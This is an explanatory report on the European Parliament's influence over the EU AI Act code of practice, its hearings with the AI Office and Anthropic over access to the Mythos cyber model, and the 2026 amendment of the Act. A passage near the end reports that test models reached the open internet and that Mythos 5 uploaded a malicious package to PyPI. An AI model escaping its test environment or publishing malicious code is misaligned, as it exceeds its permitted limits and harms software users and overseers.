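The organisations said that the negotiators had "recently confirmed" that the drafters' interpretation of systemic risk was wrong. A court would give the negotiators' letter less authority than this, but campaigners who had made similar arguments for months could now add that the people who negotiated the law agreed with them. The organisations also feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the code so that more companies would sign.

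### How the Commission and the drafters responded

Benifei thought US pressure might explain the changes. In February, Vice President JD Vance had warned European governments against tightening rules on American technology companies. Benifei told Meyer it would be "very naive" to expect concessions on the code to satisfy the Trump administration. He offered no evidence that US pressure had influenced the chairs, who had published other reasons for their decision.

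A Commission spokesperson told Meyer that the Commission would reply to the letter in due course and that it "reserves its position at this stage pending the final draft". Unlike a written parliamentary question, a letter from individual members sets no deadline for a reply.

Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the Parliament who chaired the drafting group on companies' governance of risk, was more welcoming. She acknowledged the letter's strong wording on the Act's scope and its suggestions for improving the code, and said the drafters looked forward to further discussions, but she did not promise to change the lists.

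Benifei and other former negotiators also met the AI Office's experts on the day they sent the letter. Afterwards he thought that the experts had considered the issues and that there was "space for improvement". This time the members wrote while the text could still change, since participants could comment on the third draft until 30 March and the chairs still had to write the final version.

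## What the final code changed

The final code gave the negotiators who signed the March letter roughly half of what they wanted. Since 10 July 2025, a provider that follows the code has to consider whether its most capable models threaten fundamental rights or democracy. But the provider only has to assess such a risk in depth if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, a condition the negotiators had wanted the drafters to drop.

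### How a provider identifies systemic risks

The procedure is in Measure 2.1 of the code's longest chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Four "specified" risks go straight onto every provider's list. They are the four from the third draft: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The provider looks for others in three steps:

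1. It lists risks that could come from the model and could be systemic. It works from five types of risk, which are those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses the nature of each risk and what could cause it.
3. It decides which of them are systemic.

An appendix gives examples that providers "will draw upon" when they make the list. They include discrimination, loss of privacy, threats to democratic processes, false content and child sexual abuse material, all of which the third draft had listed for "potential consideration". The final code added public mental health and the concentration of power.

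Providers must also consider serious incidents, near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's panel of independent scientists. If the AI Office published a warning about chatbots that give wrong voting dates, for example, providers would have to consider it even if the code stayed the same.

The third step will probably exclude many risks. A systemic risk must have three "essential characteristics", the three conditions in the Act's definition, including the link to high-impact capabilities. The appendix also lists "contributing" characteristics, such as harm that is hard to reverse or that grows with a model's reach. These can support a finding that a risk is systemic, but they apparently can't replace an essential characteristic.

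For every systemic risk that remains, the provider must work out how the harm could happen, gather evidence, test the model and estimate the risk. Then it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must add safeguards and start again. It must complete the whole process at least once before putting the model on the market. The provider must define measurable risk levels for the four specified risks, but it may use different criteria for any others if such levels don't fit.

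### The final text and the letter's demands

| Point | Third draft | What the letter asked for | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to fundamental rights and society | On a separate list "for potential consideration" | Providers must assess and mitigate them | Providers must consider them, and assess in depth those that meet three conditions |
| Link to advanced capabilities | A condition for any risk beyond the four | Use it to classify models, not to select risks | Still a condition |
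| Significance of the harm | One of six considerations | No further narrowing by severity or significance | Significant impact on the EU market is a condition |
| Democracy and harmful manipulation | Definition does not mention democracy | Treat risks to democracy as systemic | Definition mentions harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights |

The negotiators' main gain is the compulsory search for risks. Under the third draft, a provider could stop looking once it decided it could foresee no other systemic risk. The final code requires it to list and analyse possible risks to fundamental rights before it can reject them.

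Samwald and colleagues also added two possible causes of systemic risk: capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights, and a model's disregard for those rights.

The new definition of harmful manipulation covers the distortion of people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and no longer requires that someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken. But the distortion must now be "strategic" and target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

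The negotiators lost the legal argument about capabilities. Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) had argued in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* that the risks of a designated model were "inherently" significant. The drafters kept significance as a condition, and added that companies should resolve doubts about the appendix by considering the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

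In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the definition. They said they had written the chapter on the assumption that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They also asked the Commission to state in its enforcement priorities that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. The chairs had made the search compulsory, but they still thought that most ordinary harms should fall outside it.

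A year later the Commission described systemic risks in terms closer to those in the letter. On 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers began, it listed examples, starting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) quoted the rest of the list as "loss of control, cyber offense, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights".

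The Commission thus put fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks without distinguishing between them. A press statement doesn't amend the code, and a provider can still argue that a particular harm is not specific to advanced capabilities, though it would be harder to argue that fundamental rights are none of its concern.

### An example: false answers about voting

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it gives false information about how to vote in 3 out of 100 attempts. It also invents crimes and attributes them to members of an ethnic minority. The company's previous, much less capable model made both mistakes just as often.

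Under the third draft, the company could have set both problems aside and only recorded which risks it had selected. Accidental errors probably would not have counted as harmful manipulation, which meant targeted distortion of people's behaviour. The older model had made the same mistakes, which suggested that the problems were not specific to advanced capabilities.

Under the final code, both problems belong on the company's initial list, because the code's examples include discrimination, democratic processes and false content. The company must then analyse the causes. The appendix lists discriminatory bias, a tendency to produce misinformation and the number of users as possible causes, so a company with 50 million users in Europe could not treat its reach as irrelevant. But when the company considers the essential characteristics, it can still point to the older model and drop both problems.

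The outcome changes if the new model is also more persuasive. If people who discuss an election with it come to believe its false claims twice as often as people who used the old model, the added harm comes from a capability the old model lacked. If someone could use the new model to mislead large numbers of voters, the risk would probably count as harmful manipulation, which the company must assess under either text.

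For the invented crimes, the company would need to compare the two models again. If the new model's accusations are more detailed and believable, the company may have to treat discrimination as a systemic risk in its own right, which means developing scenarios, running tests and deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The final code therefore mostly changes how much a company has to find out before it can set a risk aside. This is useful because a company that has to compare its models may discover that the new one is worse. But it is much weaker than the duty the negotiators described, which would have required the company to assess and reduce both risks whatever the comparison showed.

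### Did the letter cause the changes?

The letter probably contributed to the changes, but nothing public shows how much. The negotiators wrote it on 25 March 2025, and the chairs met three days later to review progress on the next version, according to Agence Europe's *Rights holders and authors' collectives concerned*. The final text then moved closer to the negotiators' position on the letter's main subject.

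Benifei told Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright had made it into the final text. He was well placed to know, but he also had an obvious interest in showing that his efforts had worked. Szczepanski (2025), in *Brando Benifei believes that the Commission is not respecting the legislator's wishes*, reported that in late April he was still dissatisfied and wanted the Commission to revise the code substantially before publishing it. A month after the letter, he apparently had no firm promise that it would.

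The final code's wording is weak evidence that the negotiators influenced it. Its five types of risk match the five interests they had quoted from the Act, but the third draft had already grouped its optional risks in almost the same way because it used the same definition from the Act.

Civil society groups have at least as good a claim. They complained in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that the draft included fundamental rights only for information, "rather than indicating where investigation should start". The final code uses fundamental rights as a starting point for the provider's search, which is closer to what these groups wanted than to the mandatory assessment the negotiators demanded.

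Because the campaigners also cited the negotiators, however, some of the March letter's influence may have passed through them.

Companies and the US government mostly pushed the other way. Dutch News noted that President Trump had called in February for tariffs on countries that hindered American companies. This pressure can't easily explain why the drafters made the search for other risks compulsory, and Microsoft failed to get harmful manipulation removed from the mandatory list. The pressure might help explain why the link to advanced capabilities survived, but the Act's definition, which the chairs had no power to change, also helps explain it. It is harder to tell which way member states pushed, because most of what they told the chairs is not public.

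The best evidence would be the chairs' versions from between March and July, with dates and comments. The letter would deserve much of the credit if the compulsory search first appeared in early April, next to a note about the negotiators' objections, but little if it was already in a version from before 25 March or came in after a meeting with governments in June. The AI Office's notes on its meeting with Benifei and the comments submitted on the third draft would also help. Anyone in the EU can request such documents from the Commission, although it can refuse if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making.

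### Praise and criticism from the same members

The Parliament's first reaction to the final text was hostile. On 9 July, the day before publication, members from several groups sent the Commission written questions about the "last-minute removal of key areas", including public transparency, and about weaker rules on assessing and mitigating risks (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). According to Andrews, the members included Benifei, McNamara, Voss, Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak.

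They also asked how the Commission could think it had followed due process. They wrote that it had not consulted the Parliament on these changes, while most providers had reportedly received the full text of the final draft. Voss posted the letter on LinkedIn and said the group still felt the code narrowed the Act and created legal uncertainty.

Part of the loss of transparency dates from March. The second draft had required companies to publish redacted versions of their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* limited this to cases where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risks. The final code kept that limit and requires only summaries. Members may have been comparing the final code with an unpublished draft written after the third, in which case outsiders can't check what was removed at the last minute.

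A week later, on 16 July, Benifei and McNamara welcomed the code as co-chairs of the working group. They called it a "compromise that retains core protections" despite intense lobbying, time pressure and geopolitical tensions, as quoted in MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). They also described it as a necessary first layer of protection, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Benifei and McNamara welcome "first level of protection"*.

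The co-chairs urged all providers to sign the code and apply it in full as a sign of good faith. They wanted the Commission and member states to resist attempts to weaken it, and stressed that its value would depend on how well the AI Office monitored companies (CADE, *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, 2025).

Both men had therefore accused the Commission of weakening the code and then recommended it seven days later. The positions are compatible because, before publication, members could still hope to embarrass the Commission into restoring something. Afterwards, the realistic alternative was that a number of large companies would not sign, and attacking the text would have given them an excuse. Benifei more or less made this argument when he told Andrews that providers had obtained important concessions and so had "no excuse not to uphold the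 Code". But the endorsement also made it easier for the Commission to present the matter as closed.

### The copyright chapter

The March letter did not discuss the copyright rules, which had opponents on both sides. Under the final copyright chapter, a company that collects training data from the web must not get around paywalls and other technical barriers. It must also exclude websites known for piracy and have a contact point for complaints from rights-holders.

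The most disputed measure concerns robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner asks automated crawlers to leave certain pages alone. Companies must obey it and follow other suitable machine-readable notices. Marcelin and Apraxine explained that robots.txt was not designed for reserving copyright and that rights-holders find it too limited. One problem is that the website's owner controls the file, so a photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site cannot edit it. But rights-holders have not agreed on a replacement, and a researcher counted six other standards, so the drafters had no obvious alternative to impose.

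The final code has five copyright measures, down from six in the third draft. The dropped measure would have required companies to take reasonable steps to find out whether others had respected copyright opt-out notices when collecting data for them. Without it, the code gives a company clear duties when it runs its own crawler but much vaguer ones when it buys or downloads a dataset.

Rights-holders acknowledged some improvements but remained dissatisfied. The French Senate had warned in an opinion on the code that unambitious implementing documents would weaken European copyright law in general. The technology lobby CCIA Europe, by contrast, told Andrews that the provisions on opt-outs and on handling copyright complaints had become worse for companies since the previous draft.

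Voss had a second reason to be critical, because he was also writing a report on copyright and generative AI for the Legal Affairs Committee. In his June 2025 draft, he called for providers to disclose which protected works they had used and for rights-holders to be paid. A code of practice could not have introduced a right to payment, since it can only describe how companies comply with existing law, but the committee could use its report to ask the Commission to propose new legislation.

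### The adequacy assessment

The negotiators had asked Virkkunen to reject the code if it was unsuitable. The Commission and the AI Board had about three weeks to decide, and on 1 August both found the code adequate. The Commission concluded that the code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025).

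The Parliament had no part in this assessment. Its members' questions of 9 July could not delay it, because the Commission normally has six weeks to answer and approved the code in a little over three. Rejection was never likely, because it would have left companies with nothing to rely on one day before their duties began.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025), the assessment covered the whole code, which has twelve commitments in three chapters. The third draft had eighteen commitments, but the chairs merged or cut several in the safety chapter, which even CCIA Europe recognised as streamlining. The lower number does not prove that the duties are weaker, but the members who complained about weakening had no formal opportunity to make their case before the Commission and the AI Board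 decided.

### Who signed

Anthropic joined most of the other large Western developers in signing the whole code. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, justified the company's refusal to sign by saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The members who criticised the code also complained of legal uncertainty, but they thought it arose because the code fell short of the Act. Since Meta has not promised to follow the code, it has to search for risks to fundamental rights only if the Commission interprets the Act itself as requiring this.

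xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, called the copyright rules an over-reach. It therefore accepted the one chapter that the March letter had been about, and its chatbot Grok has to go through the same search for discrimination, false content and threats to elections as the models of companies that signed everything.

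## Hearings with the AI Office and with AI companies

Once the code was final, members of the Parliament could no longer influence its wording, but they could question the officials who applied it and the companies that had signed it. The most contentious hearings concerned Claude Mythos, a model so good at hacking that its developer, the US company Anthropic, gave it only to selected organisations. These hearings led to some public statements and some bad press for Anthropic, but members obtained no documents or deadlines. The EU eventually gained access to Mythos, probably more because of the Commission's negotiations and decisions in Washington than because of the hearings.

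### How a committee hearing works

Under the European Parliament's *Rule 222* (2025), a committee's chair invites the Commission and other EU institutions on its behalf, while the committee decides whether to invite outsiders such as companies. A formal hearing of experts also needs approval from the Bureau, the senior members who run the Parliament's administration. Putting guests on the agenda of an ordinary meeting is quicker, and journalists tend to call both formats hearings.

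The choice of guests can be political. The Good Lobby's *How the EU Parliament selects its experts* criticised the Constitutional Affairs Committee because its chair could choose experts without clear criteria or real checks by the other political groups. Since July 2023, lobbyists have had to be in the EU's Transparency Register to take an active part in events at the Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *Active participation of lobbyists in internal European Parliament events*.

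The chair decides who speaks. By custom, speakers for the political groups go first, roughly in order of the groups' size, and each has only a minute or two. Guests often answer several members' questions together, which makes it easy to skip an awkward one, and a member may not get a second turn to point this out.

The EU treaties require the Commission to answer members' questions, but not to send the particular official a committee wants to hear. It usually sends someone, often a director rather than the commissioner. Since July 2024, the Parliament has had a stronger format for questioning commissioners, called the "special scrutiny hearing". *The European Parliament's new Rules of Procedure* (Mańko, 2024) describes it as part of a wider reform. Under the European Parliament's *Rule 141* (2025), the Parliament's president and group leaders can call such a hearing at short notice on an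 issue of major political importance, and a committee or 72 members can propose one. None of the sessions described here took this form, so members questioned Virkkunen's officials rather than Virkkunen herself.

Companies have no duty to attend hearings. Only a committee of inquiry can have the Parliament's president formally request documents and witnesses, under Rule 215. The Parliament cannot fine a company that stays away, but it can withdraw its lobbyists' access badges, as it did to Amazon in February 2024 after the company turned down invitations from the employment committee. Losing the badges inconveniences a company with a large Brussels office, but its lobbyists can still meet Commission officials and can see MEPs outside the Parliament building.

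Rule 222 does not provide for any follow-up. The committee does not have to write a report, and guests do not have to send answers to questions they left unanswered. Members who want to follow up have to send a written question, draft a resolution or invite the same people again.

### September 2025: no "overall" pause

On 22 September 2025 Yvo Volman, the Commission's director for data, appeared before LIBE. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had said the week before that the Commission should consider pausing the AI Act, and businesses were calling for a two-year delay. Volman told members, "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act," as Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) reported. He said the Commission's planned package to simplify digital law would not completely overhaul the Act.

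On 19 November the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. The resulting law moved the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

Volman's statement was still accurate, because he had ruled out only an "overall" moratorium, and the bans on certain practices and the duties of model providers stayed in force. But for a company that sells recruitment software, the postponed rules were most of what mattered in the Act, and it got two-thirds of the delay that businesses had wanted. A question about whether the Commission would move any individual deadline might have been more informative, even if he had refused to answer it.

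Members are not in a strong position to complain that the Commission misled them. On 26 March 2026 the Parliament backed its own version of the amendment, which set fixed new dates for high-risk systems, by 569 votes to 45, according to its *Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection*.

### February 2026: two texts at one meeting

The working group's meeting of 4 February 2026 had two panels. In the first, experts drafting a second code of practice updated members on their progress. That code concerns Article 50 of the AI Act, under which people must be able to identify AI-generated or manipulated content, including deepfakes. It is voluntary, like the code for general-purpose models, and the AI Office again organised the drafting. In the second panel, Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, presented the proposed amendment of the Act and discussed it with members.

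The Parliament would adopt its position on the amendment seven weeks later, so Sioli had a good reason to find out what members would accept. But members had no vote on the labelling code, and its drafters did not have to change it in response to their comments.

The European Parliament has published the meeting's topics and speakers but not the questions or replies, so outsiders can't tell whether the meeting affected either text. Members did meet the drafters before the texts were finished, as they had with the first code in December 2024.

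### Why members wanted access to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that in its first month the model found more than 10,000 serious and previously unknown security flaws, and that it wrote a working attack at the first attempt in more than 83% of cases. Anthropic restricted access to Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Most of the first participants were American. European banks and governments used some of the same software, but no EU institution could try the model or see what it had found.

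On 17 April Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, pointed out that Anthropic had committed to the code. He said this included a duty to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", RTÉ reported. This was a broad reading of the code, which explains duties for models on the EU market. Even if Regnier was right, Anthropic's duty to assess its model did not give the Commission access to it.

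### 6 May 2026: a hearing without the company

IMCO held a session on the cybersecurity risks of Mythos and similar models on 6 May. Anthropic declined to attend because the invitation had come "at short notice", according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Renew and The Left groups said they regretted the refusal. That left the committee to question officials from the AI Office, the Commission's digital department and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, none of which had access to Mythos.

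Most of the questions were broad, judging by Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. Christel Schaldemose, who chairs the Digital Services Act group, asked whether the EU had the money and skills to defend itself. She wanted the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, to apply sooner. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, thought most of the risk came from old software and asked for guidelines to help companies get rid of such software. Leila Chaibi of The Left doubted that EU law could deal with openly available models, which developers in China and elsewhere might produce within six to twelve months.

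Despina Spanou, a deputy director-general in the digital department, replied that existing EU law was "designed to be future-proof" and that the EU now had to implement it properly. She conceded that talks on a new Cybersecurity Act might reveal gaps. Neither published account mentions an offer to bring the Cyber Resilience Act forward from December 2027.

Sioli gave the most specific answers. She said the AI Office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained access to the model. The Office had still analysed it, presumably using what Anthropic and others had published, and found "significant capabilities". She also described the enforcement powers that the Commission would have from 2 August, including access to models. The AI Act already set out these powers, but now the head of the AI Office had described them publicly in a discussion of one company's model.

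Hans de Vries of ENISA was calmer than many of the members. He expected difficult years, with more attacks on many organisations, but did not think such models would be "security's doomsday". Companies were already using less advanced models to repair their own flaws.

Sioli's answer left two problems unresolved. First, the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and it was debatable whether that included a model that Anthropic had given to a few dozen mostly American organisations. Second, ENISA and the AI Office would need the model for different purposes. The AI Office can demand access to check whether a provider complies or to investigate systemic risks. The office might learn how dangerous Mythos is this way, but it would not find the flaws in a hospital's software, which was the purpose of a place in Project Glasswing.

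### An offer in June, access in September

By early June, Anthropic had only made an offer, though some reports at the time gave the impression that the EU had got what it wanted. ENISA had to wait three more months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May | IMCO hears officials without Anthropic |
| 11 May | The Commission says it has had four or five meetings with Anthropic; OpenAI offers the EU a rival model |
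| 28 May | Commission officials are due in San Francisco for talks with Anthropic |
| 30–31 May | Anthropic tells the Commission that ENISA may join Project Glasswing |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and its more restricted version, Fable 5 |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the ban |
| 1 July | The Commission says that ENISA still has no access |
| 14 July | Anthropic appears before IMCO |
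| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers begin |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5 |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) first reported Anthropic's offer to give ENISA access to the model on 1 June, citing unnamed people. But Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes an ENISA source as saying that access "has not yet been confirmed". The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA could use the model securely.

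The US government then intervened, and Anthropic had to cut off all non-US users. The Commission responded that export controls should not be discriminatory, according to the headline of Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). After the ban ended, Fable 5 became widely available again, but at first only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. On 1 July the Commission acknowledged that the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" and promised to intensify its talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

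### 14 July 2026: Anthropic appears

IMCO had asked for Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff who had joined in April. He introduced himself as a technical expert, and members worried that he could not answer policy questions. SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation*, a summary of Politico's coverage, reports that he also seemed to be reading out his replies, which led to questions about whether an AI had written them.

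Kim van Sparrentak asked what Anthropic was doing to keep people and businesses safe in Europe as well as the US, and to prevent anyone from using the model as a geopolitical weapon. Dirk Gotink, another Dutch member, said the American ban showed that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had assumed.

Greenberg said that Project Glasswing had grown to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and that he expected competitors to have similarly capable models within months. He acknowledged the "additional geopolitical complexity" of the past month. He said Anthropic would keep working with the US government on a more predictable arrangement for customers and other governments, and that it welcomed its talks with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA. According to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, Greenberg gave no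 date for ENISA's access. Van Sparrentak concluded afterwards that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

That may be unfair to Greenberg, who could hardly promise access that might depend on the US government. A technical witness could also have been useful if members had asked how Anthropic tests the model or who can use it. But IMCO wanted to know what the company would do for Europe, and Anthropic had sent someone who could not easily make commitments on its behalf.

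Sioli told members that the Commission's new action plan on cybersecurity and AI contained a blueprint for organising access to advanced models, including how to choose trusted users. According to Techzine, the Commission also plans a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. If the blueprint and the platform work, the EU may not have to negotiate access from scratch for every new model.

### How far the hearings explain ENISA's access

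The May hearing may have influenced Anthropic's offer, which came less than four weeks later, but euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several national governments had also demanded access. In June, The Next Web attributed Anthropic's apparent change of mind to the finance ministers, the bank and the Commission, and did not mention the Parliament. The offer's timing also fits the Commission's trip better than the hearing. According to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026), Commission officials were due in San Francisco on a Thursday, and Anthropic communicated the offer that weekend.

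OpenAI added to the pressure on Anthropic by offering the EU its own cyber model within a week of the hearing. George Osborne, the former British minister who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI companies should not be the "sole arbiters of cyber safety". This made Anthropic look less cooperative than its main competitor. Anthropic's absence from the IMCO hearing may have made the offer more attractive to announce, but OpenAI had obvious commercial reasons to make it anyway.

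Within the Parliament, a letter is somewhat more likely than the hearing to have contributed to the agreement. In May, 30 members from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic offered exactly that, whereas many of the questions at the 6 May hearing were about laws and Europe's own capabilities. At a plenary debate the same month, the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová wanted the EU to get the model "at any cost and as quickly as possible", Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reported. The Commission has not said whether any of this pressure led to the agreement.

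In May, the White House already opposed giving more organisations access to Mythos because of security concerns, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026). The June ban then made the offer unusable for more than two weeks. Members could embarrass Anthropic but had no means of pressuring the US government.

The July hearing probably had very little to do with Anthropic granting access. The company had offered it six weeks earlier, and the remaining obstacles were the terms and American approval. The start of the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August gave Anthropic a stronger reason to reach an agreement. However, in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), Regnier credited "constructive engagement" and did not mention a formal demand.

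Anthropic was criticized for not attending the May hearing, which is probably why it sent a representative to the July hearing.

### What members could use afterwards

Sioli's statement in May was probably the most useful thing members got from these sessions, because it gave a date, 2 August, after which the Commission could no longer tell them that it had to wait for its powers. But Sioli had not said what the Commission would do with them. Regnier had likewise promised that the Commission would obtain access to Mythos "if needed", which left that judgment to the Commission.

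Embarrassment may have helped persuade Anthropic to send a witness, but members could not choose the witness or make him answer. Embarrassment is even less effective with the Commission when its officials have already admitted the problem. After Sioli said that the Office lacked access, members could express outrage but could not set a deadline for the Office to get access.

The hearings also left members short of detail, and the full terms of ENISA's access are still not public. Techzine reported that ENISA may use the model only for defence and does not have the later version, 5.1. The Next Web noted that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had specified which configuration ENISA was testing. The configuration matters because different safeguards could give different results.

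Anthropic itself published some of the most specific information about the model's safety. Its 9 September assessment covered four models that had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. Members had questioned Greenberg about the security of Anthropic's products in July, but the published accounts of that session do not mention these incidents, and he may not have known about them.

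A written question to the Commission would suit some of this better than a hearing. Members could ask which version ENISA has, who else may see its findings and whether the AI Office has requested its own access. The Commission would have to reply, though it could invoke confidentiality. Members cannot send Anthropic such a question, so they would still need the company to accept an invitation.

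## The 2026 amendment of the AI Act as a means of influence

The Parliament has the most power over the AI Act when the EU is amending it, because no amendment can pass without its consent. But only the Commission can propose an amendment. When it did so on 19 November 2025, members gained a vote on several matters they could previously only comment on, including codes of practice, the AI Office's powers and the dates on which parts of the Act would apply. They had some success with the dates but changed very little in the provisions on general-purpose models.

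### Why members had to wait for the Commission

Members who wanted an independent AI agency, or a definition of systemic risk that clearly covered discrimination, could ask the Commission for a proposal but could not table one themselves. The Commission decided when to reopen the Act and which articles to include.

The Commission also keeps some control over a proposal after making it. The Council normally needs unanimity to accept a change that the Commission opposes, and the Commission can, within limits, withdraw the proposal. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, on which Axel Voss was the Parliament's rapporteur.

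Once a proposal exists, however, members can add provisions that the Commission did not ask for. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Commission's proposal had no such ban. McNamara suggested exploring one for non-consensual images on the day he became a rapporteur, in a statement that the Irish news site Gript published. The Parliament was not solely responsible for the ban, since the Council had to agree and a scandal over "nudification" tools had already created pressure to act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission's proposal.

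*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament's resolution on the final text of the amendment, confirms that members voted on 16 June 2026. The Council made its decision on 29 June. A timeline by the European Parliamentary Research Service wrongly says that both institutions adopted the amendment on 29 May, possibly meaning 29 June. The regulation by the European Parliament and Council appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the rules on high-risk systems would otherwise have started to apply.

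### The complaint about how the Commission prepared the proposal

Shortly before the trilogue, 40 organisations asked the Parliament and the Council to reject the proposal. In Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, they complained that the Commission had not assessed the proposal's impact or consulted the public adequately, and that the changes went far beyond the technical ones it was supposed to make.

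In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission had already called the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no policy options that an impact assessment could usefully compare. It also reported 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025, 513 to a call for evidence that autumn, and 106 to a separate survey of small and medium-sized companies.

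These figures are less impressive than they look. The three spring consultations were about a strategy for using AI, a cybersecurity law and a data strategy, with some questions on simplification. The autumn call covered the whole package of digital laws and closed five weeks before the Commission published its proposal. The Commission also discussed the package with member states in Council working parties in June and September, but its account mentions no such discussion with the Parliament.

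Another 35 organisations and researchers objected that the Commission had tested its ideas only in "Reality Checks" with a small group drawn mostly from industry, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The AI Act provides for an advisory forum that includes civil society. Applications to join closed in September 2025, but the forum still did not exist seven months later.

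The Commission's answer is weakest on the impact assessment. The Commission could have compared a six-month delay with a sixteen-month one, or considered postponing only the rules for which companies lacked standards. The delay is more than a technical change, because people whose job applications are rejected by a computer would go without the Act's protection for sixteen more months. The Commission did have a practical reason to hurry, since the original rules were due to apply in less than nine months.

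### An overseer as rapporteur

In January 2026 McNamara became LIBE's rapporteur on the amendment, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP, became IMCO's. Both already belonged to the working group on the Act, which McNamara co-chaired, as Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) notes.

This gave the rapporteurs a head start. The group had spent more than a year hearing from the AI Office, standards bodies and regulators, so the rapporteurs already knew before the Commission's proposal that standards were late and national authorities missing. They could also use the group to question the AI Office about the proposal, as they did in February, before the Parliament settled its position.

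Holding both roles could also create a conflict. An overseer should be willing to embarrass the Commission, whose cooperation a rapporteur needs in the trilogue. Rapporteurs also tend to defend what they have negotiated. If the AI Office later struggles with its new powers, McNamara will have to judge an arrangement he helped create.

Parliaments often both make laws and oversee their implementation, and Benifei had already moved from negotiating the Act to overseeing it. The Commission also needed the Parliament's goodwill. In March, the Parliament was also working on other proposals from the same package, on data rules and digital wallets for businesses (European Parliament, 2026).

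Nothing public suggests that McNamara was lenient with the Commission. But the group's experience had surprisingly little visible effect on the provisions on the AI Office, the part of the Act it should have known best.

### What changed between the proposal and the final text

The European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating document dated 8 May, sets the three institutions' versions beside the draft agreement. The Parliament's influence on the amendment is therefore much easier to trace than its influence on the code of practice.

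| Point | Commission's proposal | Parliament's position | Final text | Result for the Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Depends on a Commission decision, with latest dates | Fixed dates | Fixed dates | Gained |
| AI Office's powers over AI systems | Commission defines them by implementing act | No change to this | The law defines them | Did not try, but benefited |
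| Aims of the AI Office | Nothing new | Promote innovation, competitiveness and fundamental rights | Nothing new | Lost |
| Code for general-purpose models | Commission assesses it, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion | The same for the opinion of other relevant authorities | As the Commission proposed | Lost |
| Code on labelling AI content | Commission "may" assess it | Commission "shall" assess it | Commission "shall" assess it | Gained |
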